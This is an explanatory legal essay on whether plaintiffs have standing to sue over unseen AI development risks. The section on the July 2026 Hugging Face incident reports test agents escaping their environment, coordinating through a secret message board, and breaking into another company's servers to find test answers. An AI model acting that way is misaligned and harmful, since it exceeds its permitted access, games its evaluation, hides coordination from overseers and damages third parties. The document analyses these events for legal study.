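# Standing to Sue over Risks from AI Development That the Public Cannot See

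## What a plaintiff must show, and which AI work the public cannot see

Standing is the rule that a person may bring a case only if they have a sufficient personal stake in it. In US federal courts, the rule comes from Article III of the Constitution, which limits those courts to deciding "cases" and "controversies". A federal judge who finds that a plaintiff lacks standing dismisses the case without deciding whether the defendant broke the law.

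The rule makes it especially hard to sue over the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The companies that build the most capable AI models do much of their dangerous work before a product exists or apart from one. Outsiders rarely see this work and usually cannot point to any harm it has done them.

### The three elements

The modern form of the test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). A federal plaintiff must show:

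- injury in fact, meaning a harm that is concrete, that affects the plaintiff personally, and that has either happened already or is imminent;
- traceability, meaning that the injury comes from the defendant's conduct and not from the independent choices of someone outside the case;
- redressability, meaning that a court order would probably prevent or repair the injury.

A farmer whose field a factory has flooded easily meets all of these requirements, but the plaintiffs in *Lujan* did not. The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult the government's wildlife officials before funding projects that might wipe out a protected species. In 1986 the government issued a rule that dropped this duty for projects in foreign countries, and wildlife groups sued. Two of their members gave sworn statements. Joyce Kelly had visited Egypt and hoped to return to see the Nile crocodile,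 which she thought an American-backed dam project would harm. Amy Skilbred had visited Sri Lanka and hoped to go back for the elephants and leopards, but when lawyers asked for a date, she had no plans and mentioned the civil war. The Court was willing to assume that the projects threatened the animals, but it found no imminent injury to either woman because an intention to return "some day" did not show that the damage would affect her. A plaintiff who proves that an AI model is dangerous must still show that the danger will imminently injure them.

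In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court restated the test in plainer words. Doctors and medical associations had challenged the Food and Drug Administration for relaxing its rules on mifepristone, an abortion drug that they neither prescribed nor used. Justice Kavanaugh's opinion repeated a question that Justice Scalia once put to would-be plaintiffs: "What's it to you?" A strong moral or political objection is not a sufficient answer. The Court unanimously ruled against the plaintiffs and rejected the suggestion that they must have standing because otherwise perhaps nobody would. On this view, some disputes are for elected officials rather than courts to resolve, and a dispute over a risk that has not yet affected anyone in particular is likely to be one of them.

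In both cases the plaintiffs sued the government over how it regulated somebody else, and the Court treats standing as substantially harder to show in such suits than in suits over rules that bind the plaintiff. The plaintiffs had to predict both what the government would do and how the people it regulated would respond. Someone who sues an agency for not regulating an AI developer must also predict how the developer would respond to regulation, while someone who sues the developer directly avoids that step.

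The plaintiff must prove all three elements, and under *Lujan* the burden grows as the case goes on. If the defendant asks the judge to dismiss the complaint at the start, general factual allegations of injury may be enough, because the judge presumes that they cover the specific facts needed. If the defendant later asks for summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial, the plaintiff must produce specific facts in sworn statements or other evidence. Kelly and Skilbred failed at this stage. At trial the evidence must support every fact about standing that the defendant disputes. Discovery, in which each side can compel the other to hand over evidence, normally comes after the judge has ruled on the request to dismiss, so a person suing over work inside a company has to survive that request with what she could learn from outside.

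### Having a claim, winning it, and what to ask for

Standing is separate from having a cause of action, the legal rule that entitles a plaintiff to a remedy if she proves her facts. The U.S. Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* illustrates the difference. TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, kept files that wrongly marked people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. A federal statute gave consumers a right to sue agencies that failed to take reasonable care over accuracy, and 8,185 people sued together. The 1,853 people whose misleading reports TransUnion had sent to outside businesses had standing. The other 6,332 did not, although the parties had assumed that TransUnion broke the statute in their cases too. The Court compared their files to an insulting letter that its writer keeps in a desk drawer and never sends.

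That comparison weakens the case of anyone suing over work that stays inside a company. It fits less well when the work involves an AI model with access to computers, because the model, unlike a letter in a drawer, can act by itself on systems outside the company that runs it.

Standing is also a separate question from whether the defendant broke the law. In the mifepristone case, a federal appeals court found that the plaintiffs would probably succeed in showing that some of the agency's changes were unlawful, but the Supreme Court rejected the case for lack of standing without deciding whether that was right. A person with an obvious injury can also lose because no law forbade what the defendant did.

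Finally, a plaintiff must show standing for each remedy she wants. Damages compensate for a past injury, while an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop, requires a sufficient likelihood of future injury. The standard example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983). Adolph Lyons alleged that police officers stopped him over a traffic violation and put him in a chokehold, though he offered no resistance. He asked for damages and an injunction. According to the ABA Journal, the majority held that even if Lyons could seek damages, he had no standing to seek the injunction, because that required a "real and immediate threat" of the same thing happening to him again. This matters for AI because most people who worry about a developer's methods want a judge to order changes, and one past injury does not by itself give them standing to seek that order. Federal courts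 have developed several tests for how likely and how soon the next injury must be.

### Four kinds of hidden development work

Hidden development work is any training, weight security, safety testing or internal use of AI models that produces nothing the public sees. Each kind of work can endanger people outside the company in a different way.

Training gives a model its abilities by adjusting its internal numbers over a vast quantity of examples and practice tasks. It can instil habits that nobody chose. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that elaborate forms of cheating became more common during one training run, and that the training then reinforced them. A model in training can also affect outsiders directly, because developers now train models as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. According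 to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on 13 May 2026 an agent in a training experiment looked for a missing file using an access token that belonged to a user of another company's website and had been left exposed online.

Weight security means protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring or the separate filters that the developer places around its products to block dangerous requests. The harm would come later, from the thief, and the victims might never learn which model had been used against them or where it came from. A theft need not interrupt the developer's business, so there may be no outward sign of it.

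Safety testing protects the public when a developer does it well, but a skipped or careless test can leave a dangerous ability undiscovered. The testing itself can also be dangerous. To find the limits of a model's abilities, a developer may switch off the safeguards it uses in its products and have the model try, for example, to break into computers. Such a test is meant to produce only results for the company's own use.

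Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, before or without public release. The model may write the company's software or run its experiments, with access to computers that customers cannot reach. The effects of a mistake or deliberate evasion there can spread to outside systems. Customers and independent researchers cannot examine a model they have never been offered, and may not know it exists.

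### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 one of these hidden activities injured an outsider. OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. Much of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and mostly apart from one another, but it failed to do either.

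According to OpenAI, agents got onto the public internet starting on 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold answers to the test, and they began breaking in with login credentials they had found exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data.

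An internal team at OpenAI had already seen agents passing messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the same test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

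The public learned of all this in stages:

- On 16 July Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced a break-in by an autonomous AI system. The company did not know which model was behind it. It had rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and told law enforcement.
- On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done it during an internal test. It had noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and made the connection the next day.
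- On 28 July OpenAI added that the unreleased model was an internal prototype, and that agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident.
- On 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI first disclosed that the agents had worked together through a secret message board, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).
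- On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published theirs.

The outside groups supplied the number of agents. METR (2026) counted roughly 1,200 that had found a way to communicate. These agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them went on to take part in the attack. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test in all. OpenAI's report did not include a figure for the attackers, but the company told reporters that METR's was accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

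Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from OpenAI or from researchers it gave access to. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so the company is the only source for the warnings of May and June. The technology newsletter Platformer points out that OpenAI was not required to publish this much detail.

Hugging Face would have little trouble establishing standing to seek damages, because someone else's software entered its machines and its staff had to spend time on repairs. But for several days neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew who had caused the injury. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI discovered its own role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might have had a clear injury but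 no defendant to trace it to. An advocacy group sued over the incident in a California state court on 29 September, as Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, but Hugging Face has not joined the suit.

### Four example situations

Whether a court would hear a case about hidden AI work depends heavily on the facts, so it helps to work from a few fixed scenarios. One is based on the July incident, and the others are hypothetical.

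1. Poorly secured weights: a developer leaves the weights of a very capable model where a skilled thief could copy them. Nobody knows of any theft.
2. The skipped test: a developer puts a new model to work inside the company without first running its usual test for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computers.
3. The break-in: agents under test get out of their test environment and break into another company's systems.
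4. The abandoned framework: a developer has published a safety framework, a statement of the dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It then departs from the framework. Nobody knows of any harm.

Traceability is hardest to show when the risk comes from poorly secured weights. Someone would have to steal the weights, and someone would then have to use them against the plaintiff. Both are independent choices by third parties, and the plaintiff would need good evidence that they are predictable. The injury is hard to call imminent for much the same reason. Redressability is less of a problem, since an order to secure the weights would make theft less likely if it came in time.

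Imminence is the weak point in a claim over the skipped test. Even the developer may not know whether the model can do anything dangerous, and the result of the missing test would have been the plaintiff's best evidence. Even if the model is certainly dangerous, she is in the same position as Kelly and Skilbred, facing a threat that she cannot connect to herself at any particular time. Redressability is also somewhat difficult, because a test only measures a danger. A judge could order one, but somebody would still have to act on the result.

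The company hacked in the break-in has all three elements if it sues for money. If it seeks an injunction, the difficulty is proving likely future injury, because the company, like Lyons, must show that the same thing threatens to happen to it again. It is easier to argue that another break-in will happen somewhere than that it will happen to the same company. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible cases of agents misbehaving, but that figure does not identify who will be hit next. Other members of the public, whose systems the agents never entered, have not suffered even a past injury.

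A claim over the abandoned framework fails earlier, because the plaintiff has no concrete and personal injury. The developer broke its word to everyone equally, and a plaintiff who lost nothing by it is asking the court to make a company behave properly. *TransUnion* holds that this is not a ground for standing, even where a statute gives her the right to sue. She would have a stronger case for standing if she had invested in the company because of what the framework promised and lost some of that money when the truth came out.

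## When a risk counts as an injury in federal court

Hidden AI development has not yet harmed most of the people who would like to sue over it, so a federal judge must decide whether the risk of harm is enough of an injury for the case to go ahead. The decision depends on how imminent and concrete the harm is, and on whether the plaintiff has more at stake than a bystander. The Supreme Court has never set a numerical threshold for how likely the harm must be, and its wording of the standard has changed from case to case.

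### Imminence

The strictest wording of the test comes from the Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). A federal statute let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad, including their conversations with Americans. Lawyers and human rights, labour and media organisations sued because their work involved talking to people abroad with suspected ties to terrorism. The surveillance was secret, so they could not tell whether the government had ever listened to them. The Court held that they lacked standing because a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", not merely possible.

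Bradley and Young (2024), in *Standing and Probabilistic Injury*, list the steps that stood between the plaintiffs and the injury they feared:

- The government had to choose one of their foreign contacts as a target, since the law did not let it target the plaintiffs themselves.
- It had to rely on the statute that the plaintiffs were challenging, although it had other legal powers to do the same thing.
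- A special court that supervises this surveillance had to approve the request.
- The interception had to work, and to catch a conversation in which a plaintiff took part.

Harm from poorly secured model weights would depend on a similar chain of events, from the theft of the weights to an attack that reaches the plaintiff. The *Clapper* plaintiffs could at least identify the conversations they feared would be intercepted, but a person who fears an attack using a stolen AI model cannot name the attacker, the method or the date.

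The *Clapper* plaintiffs also argued that they were already injured because they were taking costly measures to keep their conversations confidential. The Court rejected this too, reasoning that people cannot create standing by paying to avoid a harm that is not imminent enough. A hospital that buys extra network protection because it fears stolen AI models has lost money, but under *Clapper* that expense counts as an injury only if the harm it fears is imminent enough.

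A year later, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Court used a formula more generous to plaintiffs. An anti-abortion group feared prosecution under an Ohio law against false statements in election campaigns. The Court held that a future injury is sufficient if it is certainly impending or if there is a "substantial risk" that it will occur. Bradley and Young think the Court treated the two phrases as interchangeable, and they doubt that either helps a judge much. Justice Breyer's dissent in *Clapper* had proposed "reasonable probability", and it is hard to say how much more probable a substantial risk is than that. A plaintiff suing over AI will rely on "substantial risk", and the defendant will quote *Clapper*, which lower courts often treat as the leading case on future injury.

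Bradley and Young would confine *Clapper* to secret government surveillance. Plaintiffs normally know whether a policy has affected them, or can find out through discovery, but in *Clapper* national security prevented the Court from simply making the government answer. A private AI company normally can't refuse to answer on that ground. But this argument helps an AI plaintiff less than it appears to, because a developer's files could show that its weights were easy to steal, but not who would steal them or whom the thief would attack. In *Clapper*, the government's files contained the answer to the main question, which was whether it had intercepted the plaintiffs' calls.

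### Concreteness

In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, 6,332 people lost because the Court held that false terrorist alerts in their credit files were not a concrete harm when the files had stayed inside the company.

To decide whether a harm is concrete, the Court compares it with harms that American courts have traditionally recognised. A false accusation in a credit file most closely resembles defamation, and a false statement cannot damage anyone's reputation until somebody else reads it. The 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses had therefore suffered a concrete harm, even if it had no further consequences. A car dealership had also refused a loan to Sergio Ramirez, the lead plaintiff.

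The other 6,332 people also argued that the false alerts put them at risk, because any business might order a report on them at any time. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four. The majority held that people who sue for damages cannot rely only on a risk of future harm, because such a risk is not a concrete harm by itself. Justice Kagan, dissenting, asked why it was speculative that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one. Within seven months, TransUnion had sent out reports on nearly a quarter of the 8,185 people in the case.

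A skipped safety test is much like one of these internal files, because the developer has failed to do something it should have done, the only trace of the failure is inside the company, and nobody outside has felt any effect. The AI plaintiff is worse off in that each of TransUnion's files at least named the person suing over it, while a skipped test doesn't identify anyone. But she fears physical injury or financial loss, and Bradley and Young note that such harms are concrete under Article III without further inquiry, although in her case they have not happened yet.

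This makes the choice of remedy important, because the majority agreed that someone who faces a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk may seek an injunction to prevent the harm. A person who can show only a risk, and who wants a developer to protect its weights or run a missing test, should therefore seek an injunction rather than damages. She must still pass the imminence test from *Clapper* and *Susan B. Anthony List*, which *TransUnion* did not change.

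The majority also left undecided whether people exposed to a risk could seek damages for a separate present harm it caused, such as emotional distress. The 6,332 class members could not make this argument because they had no evidence that they knew about the alerts. Secrecy causes the same problem for people outside an AI company, who cannot be distressed by a danger they have never heard of. If they learn of it from a leak or a news report, they may be able to show real anxiety, but a court that accepted ordinary public anxiety as an injury would let almost anyone sue.

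### A personal stake

In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors claimed a personal stake in the relaxed rules for the abortion drug mifepristone. They argued that the rules would send more women with complications to emergency rooms, where some of the doctors would have to treat them against their consciences. A federal appeals court accepted this argument, partly because it was statistically likely that some members of the medical associations would encounter such a patient. The Supreme Court reversed because federal law already protects doctors from having to provide treatment that violates their consciences. As Bradley and Young point out, the Court therefore did not need to rule on the statistical argument.

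The doctors also claimed financial harm. According to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), they expected to lose time with other patients, face more lawsuits and perhaps pay more for insurance. The Court rejected these claims too, concerned that if doctors could sue over any policy that might bring them more patients, firefighters could sue over looser building codes. A computer security specialist who expects more emergencies because an AI developer is careless would face the same objection.

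The medical associations also claimed an injury of their own, arguing that the agency's conduct had forced them to spend money on studies and public campaigns about the drug. This theory is known as diversion of resources. The Court held that an organisation cannot acquire standing by spending money to oppose the defendant's actions. An AI safety group therefore does not suffer an injury merely by paying researchers to investigate a developer's practices.

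A harm can be personal even when many people suffer it. If attackers used a stolen AI model to shut down a city's hospitals, every patient harmed by the shutdown would have an injury. Before the attack, however, no patient would be in more danger than the rest. Federal appeals courts have generally required victims of misconduct by public officials who seek an injunction against its repetition to show that they are more likely than the general public to experience it again. By the same reasoning, Hugging Face has a better case for an injunction over the July break-in than a company chosen at random, because OpenAI's agents chose it as a likely source of answers to their test and might do so again.

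### The decisions of 2025 and 2026

The Supreme Court has since been more generous to plaintiffs in two cases, although neither involved a remote physical danger. *Diamond Alternative Energy, LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025) concerned the agency's approval of California rules that required carmakers to build more electric vehicles. Fuel producers sued the agency because fewer petrol cars meant lower fuel sales. California replied that demand for electric cars had grown so much that carmakers would build them anyway, so a court order would change nothing.

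The Court held that the fuel producers had standing. Judges must separate the predictable reactions of third parties from the speculative ones, and they may use common sense about how a market works. One additional dollar of revenue would have satisfied redressability. The producers could use the government's own statements, so they did not need any from economists or carmakers. California had estimated that its rules would reduce demand for petrol by over $1 billion from 2020, rising to over $10 billion in 2030.

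A plaintiff suing over AI risk could use the same kind of evidence. A developer that has published an estimate of how likely its weights are to be stolen, or has warned that a model could help attackers, will struggle to argue in court that the danger is imaginary. Predicting the behaviour of thieves is harder than predicting that of carmakers, but the Court does not require the predicted behaviour to be lawful. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), which the Supreme Court relied on in *Diamond*, it accepted, based on evidence of past behaviour, that a citizenship question would make some noncitizens less likely to answer the census, even though the law requires people to answer.

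Skadden's *Supreme Court Rules That Commonsense Economic Principles Can Establish Standing* (2025) cautions that the Court did not settle how far its reasoning extends to businesses further removed from the regulation. Dewey's *Quick Take* (2025) reports that the vote was seven to two. Justice Jackson dissented, arguing that the decision would feed a perception that moneyed interests have an easier time in the Court than ordinary people. Whether or not she is right, a lost sale is much easier to present as an injury than a small chance of a disaster.

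In *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections*, decided in January 2026, a congressman challenged an Illinois law that let officials count postal ballots arriving up to 14 days after election day. Seven justices agreed that he had standing. Lee, in *Court holds that all candidates can challenge rules governing vote counting*, explains that five of them adopted a categorical rule that candidates may challenge the rules for counting votes in their own elections, whether or not those rules hurt their chances. Tokaji (2026) observes that the majority opinion mentions the injury-in-fact requirement only in a footnote.

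The requirement still applies. The majority relied on the special position of candidates, comparing them to runners in a race whose length has unexpectedly changed, according to SCOTUSblog, a news site about the Court. The Rutherford Institute, a civil liberties group, complains in *U.S. Supreme Court Opens Courthouse Doors for Political Candidates* that the majority limited its ruling to candidates. The majority's reasoning may not extend to members of the public worried about an AI developer, because they are not in a contest with it.

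Justice Barrett's separate opinion in *Bost*, which Justice Kagan joined, is more useful to plaintiffs suing over AI risks. She would have found standing because the congressman had to pay campaign staff to watch the count for two more weeks. She considers money that a plaintiff reasonably spends to avoid a substantial risk of harm to be an injury. The dissenters saw such costs as self-imposed, like the precautions in *Clapper*. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, sums up the objection by noting that nothing Illinois did required a candidate to hire poll watchers.

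The Court had already accepted some precautions as injuries in *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), where farmers wanted to test their alfalfa for contamination by a genetically modified variety. If a developer's agents have attacked other companies' systems, a company with similar systems might also argue that the cost of defending itself is an injury. Its chances depend on whether a judge finds the risk of an attack substantial.

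### Small risks spread over many people

A large organisation can argue that a risk that is small for each member is nearly certain to harm at least one of them. US law lets an organisation sue on behalf of its members if at least one of them would have standing. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, accepted this argument in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006). The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group with nearly half a million members, challenged a federal rule on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. By a conservative estimate, the rule gave each person a lifetime risk of about 1 in 200,000 of nonfatal skin cancer. The court inferred that two to four members would get cancer because of the rule, and found that the group had standing.

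Another appeals court used similar arithmetic in *Florida State Conference of the NAACP v. Browning* (2008). The civil rights organisation probably had 200 members subject to a new voter registration law that allegedly blocked 2% of minority applicants. If each application has a 98% chance of success, the chance that all 200 succeed is 0.98 to the 200th power, or about 2%. The court was therefore about 98% sure that the law would block at least one member.

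The D.C. Circuit soon became more sceptical. In *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* (2007), a consumer group argued that a federal standard for tyre pressure monitors was too weak and would lead to more accidents. Brett Kavanaugh wrote the opinion, and later wrote the Supreme Court's opinions in *TransUnion*, *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* and *Diamond*. He required both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm, taking that increase into account. In his view, adding up 130,000 remote claims did not help, because each was still remote. The court asked the group for more evidence, and in 2008 it dismissed the case.

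The Supreme Court considered a version of the statistical argument in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009). The US Forest Service had exempted small timber and fire-recovery projects from its usual procedure for public notice, comment and appeal. Environmental groups challenged one project, Burnt Ridge, and had standing because a member had often visited the site and planned to return. After settling that dispute, they wanted to keep challenging the exemption itself. Justice Breyer, in dissent, would have let them. He reasoned that the groups had hundreds of thousands of members who used forests nationwide, so the exemption was virtually certain to affect some of them. Justice Scalia's majority opinion held that the groups needed a member with a concrete plan to visit an affected place, and that a statistical probability was not enough. The Court reaffirmed the ruling in 2023.

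*Summers* is hard to reconcile with *NRDC*, but the two cases involve different kinds of uncertainty. Bradley and Young distinguish uncertainty about whether a plaintiff is exposed to the defendant's conduct from uncertainty about whether an exposed plaintiff will be harmed. Most members in *Summers* would never go near an affected project, whereas every member in *NRDC* lived under the same thinning ozone layer, and it was uncertain only who would fall ill. Some appeals courts have gone further and treated exposure to a danger as an injury in itself. In *Baur v. Veneman* (2003), for example, the court allowed a challenge to the government's failure to ban meat from livestock that might have had mad cow disease. *TransUnion* now limits that approach, at least in suits for damages.

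Whether the public is "exposed" to a poorly secured AI model is open to argument. Anyone who has a bank account or relies on a local hospital could be a victim of an attack that uses the model. But until someone steals the weights, nothing has reached any of these people, and as plaintiffs they look more like forest visitors who do not know where the next timber sale will be.

### Whether courts should set a threshold at all

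Bradley and Young argue that courts should stop trying to decide how probable an injury must be. Article III sets no figure, and judges find it difficult to estimate the chance of future events. The probability also depends on how the plaintiff describes the injury. After a hacker takes someone's personal data, the chance of identity theft may be small, but if wrongful exposure to that risk is itself a harm, the injury is already certain.

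They propose that judges look first at what the law behind the claim protects. If a contract or warranty forbids one party to expose the other to a risk, for instance, creating that risk could be an injury. The judge would then check only that the plaintiff has alleged the injury in the detail courts expect of any factual claim. If the harm is too far off for a sensible decision, the judge can postpone the case under the doctrine of ripeness, which deals with disputes that come to court too early. If the harm is too unlikely, the judge can refuse an injunction, which requires proof that harm is sufficiently likely.

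This would help a business customer whose contract obliges the developer to test its models or guard their weights, although at least one appeals court has held that a breach of contract without actual harm is not an injury in fact. It would help the general public much less, because they have no such contract and would need a statute giving them a right against the risk. Bradley and Young also do not defend the statistical argument in *Summers*. They think a judge needs to see how a rule affects a particular person in real circumstances, and a calculation that it will affect somebody does not show that.

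Other scholars would be more lenient. Jonathan Nash would multiply the probability of an injury by its size and recognise standing whenever the result is above zero, subject to a discretionary limit that excludes small risks. Bradford Mank would let anyone challenge a government action that adds at least a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of death or serious injury. Nash's approach particularly favours people worried about AI catastrophes, because the size of the harm can make up for a low probability, but no majority of the Supreme Court has adopted it.

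The most serious objection to dropping the threshold is that it would let courts take over decisions that belong to legislatures. Judge David Sentelle made this argument in the 2008 *Public Citizen* decision, warning that judges who weigh probabilistic harms end up looking like legislators. Heather Elliott, a law professor, pointed out that if enough large groups joined together, they could challenge nearly any failure to enforce the law. Both were criticising statistical standing, but their concern also applies to leaving likelihood to the law of remedies. A judge usually decides on a permanent injunction near the end of a case. By then a plaintiff with a very remote risk could have gone through discovery, forcing the defendant to open its files and pay lawyers for years. Someone who wants to expose hidden development work might see that access as the proposal's main attraction, which is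 one reason to expect AI companies to resist it.

### A calculation for stolen weights

Suppose that an organisation with 500,000 members sues a developer whose weights are poorly secured, and asks for an order to secure them. Assume that:

- there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals the weights;
- there is a 5% chance that a theft leads to a mass attack;
- an attack harms 1 person in 1,000, and the members are no safer than anyone else.

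These figures are invented only to show how the argument works. The chance of a theft that leads to an attack is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 a year, or 1 in 2,000. Each member's chance of harm is 0.0005 × 0.001 = 0.0000005 a year, or 1 in 2 million. Across 500,000 members, that is 0.25 expected injuries a year.

A judge might well find that an expected quarter of an injury is too little for standing. But if the organisation counts over ten years and the annual risk stays the same, each member's chance of harm rises to about 1 in 200,000 and the expected number of injuries to 2.5, almost exactly the figures that were enough in *NRDC*. The danger is no greater, because the organisation has only chosen a longer period. This illustrates the complaint that any threshold depends on how the plaintiff frames the injury.

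The developer has a good reply to the comparison with *NRDC*. Skin cancers occur separately, so an average of 2.5 cases means there will very probably be at least one. A mass attack, however, would harm either about 500 members at once or none.

| | Risk per member | Expected injuries among members | Chance of harm to at least one member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights, one year | 1 in 2 million | 0.25 | 0.05% |
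| Stolen weights, ten years | 1 in 200,000 | 2.5 | 0.5% |
| *NRDC*, lifetime risk | 1 in 200,000 | 2.5 | 92% |

The 92% figure assumes half a million members whose cancers are independent. The court in *NRDC* could infer that some members would become ill, but a 0.5% chance does not support that inference. The organisation would have to argue that 500 injuries at once are as serious as 500 separate ones, which is Nash's approach rather than the Supreme Court's.

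Counting over ten years also makes the harm less imminent. The count holds only if the developer never improves its security and the model stays as dangerous to the public throughout as it is now, but defences may improve and newer models may replace it. The organisation can count only the part of the risk that a court order would remove. If good security would halve the chance of theft, the expected injuries an order could prevent fall to 0.125 a year, or 1.25 over ten years.

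The estimates are a bigger weakness. In *NRDC* the court could use an estimate about ozone loss and skin cancer, which scientists had studied for decades. There is no comparable record of stolen AI models and any attacks that followed. If each of the three assumptions could be ten times too high or too low, the expected number of injuries could range from 0.00025 to 250 a year. Even at the start of a case, a judge need not accept a guess just because the complaint expresses it as a percentage. Later, the organisation would need an expert who could defend the figures.

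Even good estimates might not be enough, because the harm depends on what a thief and an attacker decide to do. The developer would cite *Clapper* to argue that both decisions are speculative, while the organisation would cite *Diamond* and the census case to argue that they are predictable. To win that argument, the organisation would need evidence of attempts to steal weights from this developer or similar companies, and separate evidence that whoever obtained them would likely use them against the public.

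## How courts treated nuclear plants, a particle collider and stolen data

Federal judges have ruled on lawsuits over feared future harms from inside a facility or a database. They heard a case brought by people living near nuclear plants, but not one brought by two men who feared that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. Victims of data theft have won in some courts and lost in others, partly depending on what the thieves did with the data. Both sides in a lawsuit over poorly secured model weights would draw on these cases.

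### The neighbours of a nuclear plant

In 1957 the US government estimated that the worst accident at a fairly small nuclear reactor could kill 3,400 people immediately, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Judges as Statesmen* (1978), insurers would cover no more than $60 million per plant, and the industry would not continue without more protection. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which capped total compensation for an accident at $560 million.

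An environmental group, a labour union and people living near plants that Duke Power was building in North and South Carolina sued to have the cap declared unconstitutional. They argued that it would take away victims' right to full compensation after a disaster. Their standing did not rest on the risk of an accident, even though that risk plainly worried them.

In *Duke Power Company v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court majority based the neighbours' standing on harm from the nuclear plants' normal operation, which would heat nearby lakes and release small amounts of radiation. The trial judge had also found that the neighbours faced lower property values, a reasonable fear of the routine radiation, and the threat of a major accident. The Supreme Court decided that it did not need to consider those injuries, so standing did not depend on fear of an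 accident.

The neighbours also had to show that the cap was responsible for the warming of the lakes. The trial judge, relying heavily on what industry representatives had told Congress, found that Duke would probably not finish or run the plants without the cap. On that finding, a ruling against the cap would stop the plants and protect the lakes. Environmental Law Reporter questioned the finding because nuclear plants supplied a tenth of the country's electricity and represented $100 billion of investment, so the industry might have carried on without the cap.

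In his separate opinion in *Duke Power*, Justice Stewart argued that the neighbours lacked standing. He wrote that there had never been such an accident and that it was "sheer speculation" that one would ever occur. He also saw no relationship between the temperature of a lake and a limit on compensation. According to Environmental Law Reporter, the majority avoided relying on the accident because it was so unlikely that the Court might have had to reject the case as premature, the reason an earlier challenge to the Act had failed. Injury from an accident would otherwise have matched the legal claim perfectly. The Court found standing but upheld the cap on compensation.

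People who live near AI data centres may be able to point to similar everyday effects, such as noise or exhaust from generators. But to follow *Duke Power*, they need a lawsuit that would reduce those effects if they won. An order to guard model weights or run a skipped safety test would not reduce the noise or exhaust. A challenge to a law that capped AI developers' liability would be a close parallel if there were evidence that the developer would not run the data centre without the cap.

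A neighbour who objects to the pollution itself has a simpler case. Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Watkins* (1992) summarises a decision of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for several south-eastern states. The court held that a trial judge had been wrong to deny environmental groups standing in a water-pollution suit over a reactor that the government planned to reopen in South Carolina. The groups' injury was of the kind covered by the law they sued under. But winning that kind of suit against a data centre would reduce its pollution without making the AI models inside any safer.

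### The particle collider

In March 2008 Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva in which physicists smash subatomic particles together. They alleged that a collision might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth, or start either of two runaway reactions, one of which would turn the planet into a lump of exotic matter. They sued CERN, the European organisation that runs the collider, and two US agencies that had helped pay for it.

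US law requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of "major Federal actions" before taking them. Wagner and Sancho argued that the agencies had not done so. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al*, Judge Gillmor (2008) dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. She reasoned that jurisdiction depended on whether the American contribution counted as a major federal action, which in turn depended on how much the government had paid and how much control it had. The government presented evidence that it had contributed $531 million, less than 10% of the construction cost, and had only a non-voting observer's seat on CERN's council.

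The plaintiffs also relied on two European policy documents, including one on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to ignore a serious danger. Gillmor rejected that argument because neither document was part of US law. Someone who sues an American AI developer for ignoring an international safety declaration could expect the same ruling.

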